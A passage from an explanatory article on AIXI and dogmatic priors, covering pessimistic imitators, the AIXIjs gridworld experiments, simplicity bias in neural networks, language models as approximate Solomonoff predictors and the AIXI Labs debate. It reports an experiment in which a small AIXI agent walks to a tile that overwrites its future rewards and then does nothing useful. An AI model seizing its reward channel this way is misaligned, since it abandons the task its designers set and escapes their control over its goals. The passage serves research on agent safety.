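Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so staying close to the imitator also keeps the agent close to the person. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. It asks less often as more data come in.

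The choice of machine matters here too, because it determines the correct model's prior weight. To include the correct model with 99 per cent probability, the imitator's threshold for including a model must be below one per cent of that weight. If the correct model needs 1,000 bits, the threshold must be about 2^(−1,007). Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computing power, so they could not test it on a language model.

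## What carries over to approximations and trained models

AIXI cannot run on any computer, but the dogmatic prior does not depend on that. Leike and Hutter remark that it is a problem for almost any Bayesian agent whose environments react to its actions, if the weights can be chosen freely. Even a list of ten environments can contain five ordinary ones and the punishing twin of each that Leike's version of the proof requires.

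Designers of a computable approximation usually choose a model class, which is the set of environments the agent considers, and the weight each environment gets, rather than a reference machine. MC-AIXI, for example, uses models that predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history, and it gives simpler models more weight.

Designers who choose the class of environments can leave out every environment that contains a hell, which a universal prior does not allow. No choice of weights can then make the agent expect a hell. However, Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero, so the agent also cannot learn to expect a hell that really exists.

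### The AIXIjs experiments

In 2016, John Aslanides wrote *AIXIjs*, a program that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser, for his master's thesis at the Australian National University. As far as Aslanides knew, his experiments were the first to compare these agents in non-trivial settings. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reported some of the results.

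The agent lives on a 10 × 10 grid with walls and one reward dispenser. At each step it moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still, and it sees only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking and 10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser gives 100 points with probability 0.75, so an agent that stays there averages 75 points per step. Runs typically lasted 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results of 50 runs. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 but usually planned only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision.

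Even a 6 × 6 grid with only two kinds of tile has 2^36 (about 69 billion) possible layouts, too many for any agent to consider, so Aslanides used two smaller model classes. In the location class, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the dispenser is, so there are at most 100 hypotheses, all weighted equally. In the tile-by-tile class, the agent has a separate belief about each tile, so finding a dispenser on one tile does not change what it expects on the others.

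With the location class, the small AIXI found the dispenser and stayed there, but with the tile-by-tile class it sometimes left to look for others. An agent that seeks only knowledge visited 77 per cent of the reachable tiles on average with the location class, where it had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser, and 99 per cent with the tile-by-tile class.

Both publications found that the choice of class affects AIXI's reward, but they disagree about which class earned more, so the experiments do not show which is better. The thesis reports a considerably lower reward with the tile-by-tile class and attributes this to the maze being harder to learn with less prior information. The 2017 paper reports a significantly higher reward with the same class and attributes this to the agent exploring more and getting stuck less often.

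Aslanides also gave the small AIXI a dogmatic prior. The agent started in a corner and assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the adjacent squares being traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost 1 point per step while waiting in the corner. The grid contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward.

The probability does not have to be extreme to have this effect. Suppose the agent would expect the dispenser's full 75 points per step if the squares were safe, and let p be the probability that they are traps. Moving is worth 75(1 − p) − 5p per step and waiting is worth −1, so the agent waits if p is above 0.95, however far ahead it plans. If it expects to spend time searching for the dispenser, a lower probability is enough to make it wait.

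This run confirms that a dogmatic prior can control an agent with a finite model class and an imperfect planner. It provides little evidence about how often such priors arise, because Aslanides designed this one to make the agent fail.

A less contrived prior led to similar behaviour in an agent that always acts on the simplest environment its experience has not ruled out. The environments in the location class have programs of about equal length, so Aslanides ranked them by the dispenser's position, row by row from the starting corner. When the dispenser gave a reward every time and was near the start, this agent did much better than AIXI with equal weights. When the dispenser gave a reward only three times in four, the agent stood in its starting corner for the whole run, because the first hypothesis on its list was that the dispenser was there. Twenty steps without a reward reduce the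 probability of that hypothesis to about one in a trillion but do not rule it out. The order of the list thus had the same effect as a bad reference machine. Aslanides and colleagues describe a version of this agent that also penalises hypotheses for fitting the data badly, which solves the problem.

In another experiment, Aslanides gave the small AIXI a way to seize its reward channel. One tile let the agent replace all its future rewards with the largest whole number the software could safely represent, about 10^16. The agent looked for the dispenser until this tile came within its six-step planning horizon. It then walked straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

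The agent headed for the tile before ever trying it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The experiment therefore shows what a reward maximiser does once its model includes a way to seize the reward channel, but doesn't test whether the agent would discover one. The tile's reward is also so large that the prior makes little difference. An agent that gave the tile a one in ten trillion chance of working would still expect about 1,000 points per step from it, far more than the dispenser gives.

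One result suggests that errors in planning can matter as much as the prior. Two agents that seek improbable observations instead of reward earned more reward than the small AIXI, although all three had the same model class, weights and planning settings. The dispenser was the only source of randomness in the maze, so these two agents stayed at it once they found it. In theory, AIXI should have done at least as well on average over the environments in its prior. Aslanides could not explain the result, and more than tripling the number of futures AIXI simulated did not change the outcome. When a real system fails to explore, it may therefore be hard to tell whether its prior or its planner is responsible.

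### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which do not contain a list of environments with a prior weight for each. If a network has something like a prior, it comes from the architecture, the training method and the data.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is part of a line of research arguing that networks favour simple functions. A single artificial neuron shows how this can happen before training. Suppose the neuron has seven inputs that are each on or off, and it fires if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than zero. If we draw each weight at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, there is a 1 in 128 chance that all seven are negative and the neuron never fires. If all 2^128 possible rules for when to fire were equally likely, the rule "never fire" would have a probability of only 2^(−128).

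What counts as simple depends on the network's design, just as it depends on the reference machine in AIXI. Suppose someone adds a fixed circuit that reverses the neuron's output for an arbitrary set of input patterns. The rule "fire for exactly these patterns" now has the 1 in 128 chance that "never fire" had before. Evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions is therefore not evidence that their priors are harmless. The dogmatic machine also gives more weight to short programs, but in its language a short program can punish disobedience.

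### Language models as approximate Solomonoff predictors

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, which resembles the task of Solomonoff's predictor. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to establish the first formal connection between the two.

Wan and Mei's proof treats a trained model as part of a compression program. Text to which the model assigns a high probability gets a short code, and a program can recover the text by running the model on that code. Training raises the probability the model assigns to its data, which shortens the data's code. Wan and Mei add up the weights of the resulting programs and show that the sum never exceeds the Solomonoff prior. They argue that the sum approaches the prior as training reduces the model's prediction errors, and that the model's forecasts therefore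 approximate Solomonoff's. They do not bound the error of this approximation.

The choice of reference machine matters in this proof. Wan and Mei build the trained network into the universal machine, so programs do not have to include its parameters. On an ordinary machine, a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each could add up to 16 billion bits to every program. The machine in the proof is universal, but it has whatever biases the network acquired in training, so if the network had learned a dogma, the universal prior would contain it too.

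Wan and Mei's experiments test a practical consequence of their theory. They gave language models a few worked examples before asking them to classify text messages, emotions or news stories. The examples improved performance more when the model had been less confident of their right answers, especially for smaller models. This may be useful for writing prompts, but the experiments do not measure how close a model's predictions are to Solomonoff's.

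*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that a rival can outperform an idealised Solomonoff predictor only to the extent that the rival already contained information about the data. It also discusses preliminary evidence that this idealisation describes modern AI systems reasonably well.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. Shannon's theory of information deals with statistical regularities, while Solomonoff's deals with programs. The digits of π, for example, look random in ordinary statistical tests, so a purely statistical compressor can barely shrink them, but a short program can print them all. Solomonoff's predictor would make only a limited number of errors before predicting every further digit correctly.

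A language model that approximates Solomonoff's predictor well may still be unsafe as part of an agent. It could forecast ordinary text almost perfectly and yet be wrong about the consequences of an action that nobody has tried.

### The dispute over convergence to AIXI

AIXI Labs, a nonprofit in London, aims to prove results about AIXI and apply the most useful ones to agents built from language models. Wyeth founded it, and its core team also includes Hutter and Ebtekar. In their 2026 announcement, the founders wrote that they expect reinforcement learning agents that keep learning and plan far ahead to converge towards "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful.

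The founders of AIXI Labs argue in part that textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes no mistake is permanent. This assumption leaves out what they consider the central problem of how to teach an agent to act for people without letting it corrupt the teaching or fall into a trap. They would prefer to study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees, but they know of none for classes of environments as general as AIXI's. They also think today's AI systems already resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook methods. Wyeth provisionally defends a more modest claim, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

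The founders acknowledge that they need a more rigorous argument for convergence and are unsure what path convergence would take or how close it would come. The words "some version" are also a problem, because every agent with a finite lifetime already behaves like AIXI under some universal prior. The claim of convergence therefore predicts behaviour only if it also specifies which priors training tends to produce.

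A critic of the programme finds it plausible that, in theory, one can define a series of agents with ever longer horizons that approaches AIXI. But the critic sees little reason to expect systems trained with popular methods to approach it, because those methods use reward as a signal in short episodes and so solve a different problem.

Training in short episodes also affects the dogmatic prior. Each episode starts afresh, so an action that ruins one does no harm in the next. Developers can let a system try an action that seems ruinous thousands of times and reinforce it whenever it turns out well, which would correct many unfounded expectations of harm. After training, the system may face situations that nobody can reset, and its behavior there can depend on expectations that no episode tested.

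AIXI Labs does not plan to train language models to be more like AIXI, and says it would sooner argue against it. It wants to develop safeguards based on Cohen's cautious agents, such as Golden Handcuffs, and test them on real systems. The founders think this could succeed only if powerful AI takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be fairly easy. They add that even a complete theory of how networks generalise would not settle which kind of generalisation developers should aim for.

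### Testing a trained model for a dogma

Suppose a programming agent always rewrites a whole file, even to correct one character, because it expects any smaller edit to destroy the project. Its forecasts about rewriting files may be excellent, but it never finds out that it is wrong about small edits because it never tries one. This would be the equivalent of a dogmatic prior in a trained model.

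The agent might also rewrite files merely out of habit. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually train language-model agents by starting from a predictive model and adjusting its behaviour directly, rather than by having the agent plan using the model's predictions. Such an agent can be very unlikely to make a small edit even if it doesn't expect the edit to lead to anything bad.

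Developers could try to distinguish dogma from habit by asking the agent to forecast the result of a small edit, then having it make that edit on a copy of the project. An agent with a dogma should predict disaster and become more willing to make small edits once it sees that the copy still works. An agent with a habit should predict an ordinary result and might not change its behaviour after one success. The test would work best for a simple dogma, since an agent with a more elaborate one might expect disaster only after the tenth edit. The test also assumes that the agent's stated forecasts match the expectations that guide its actions.

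Unlike AIXI, trained agents can choose actions at random, so they sometimes take unlikely actions that training can then reinforce. An agent that makes a small edit with probability one in a million will make it about once in every million opportunities. If the probability is one in a billion, the agent may never make the edit during training.

The experiments with *AIXIjs* tested a dogma that Aslanides had written into the agent's prior. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues used a trained model, Mixtral, in a role similar to a prior, but they tested whether an agent would exploit behaviour to which the model assigned low probability. Neither study tested for a dogma that had arisen through training.
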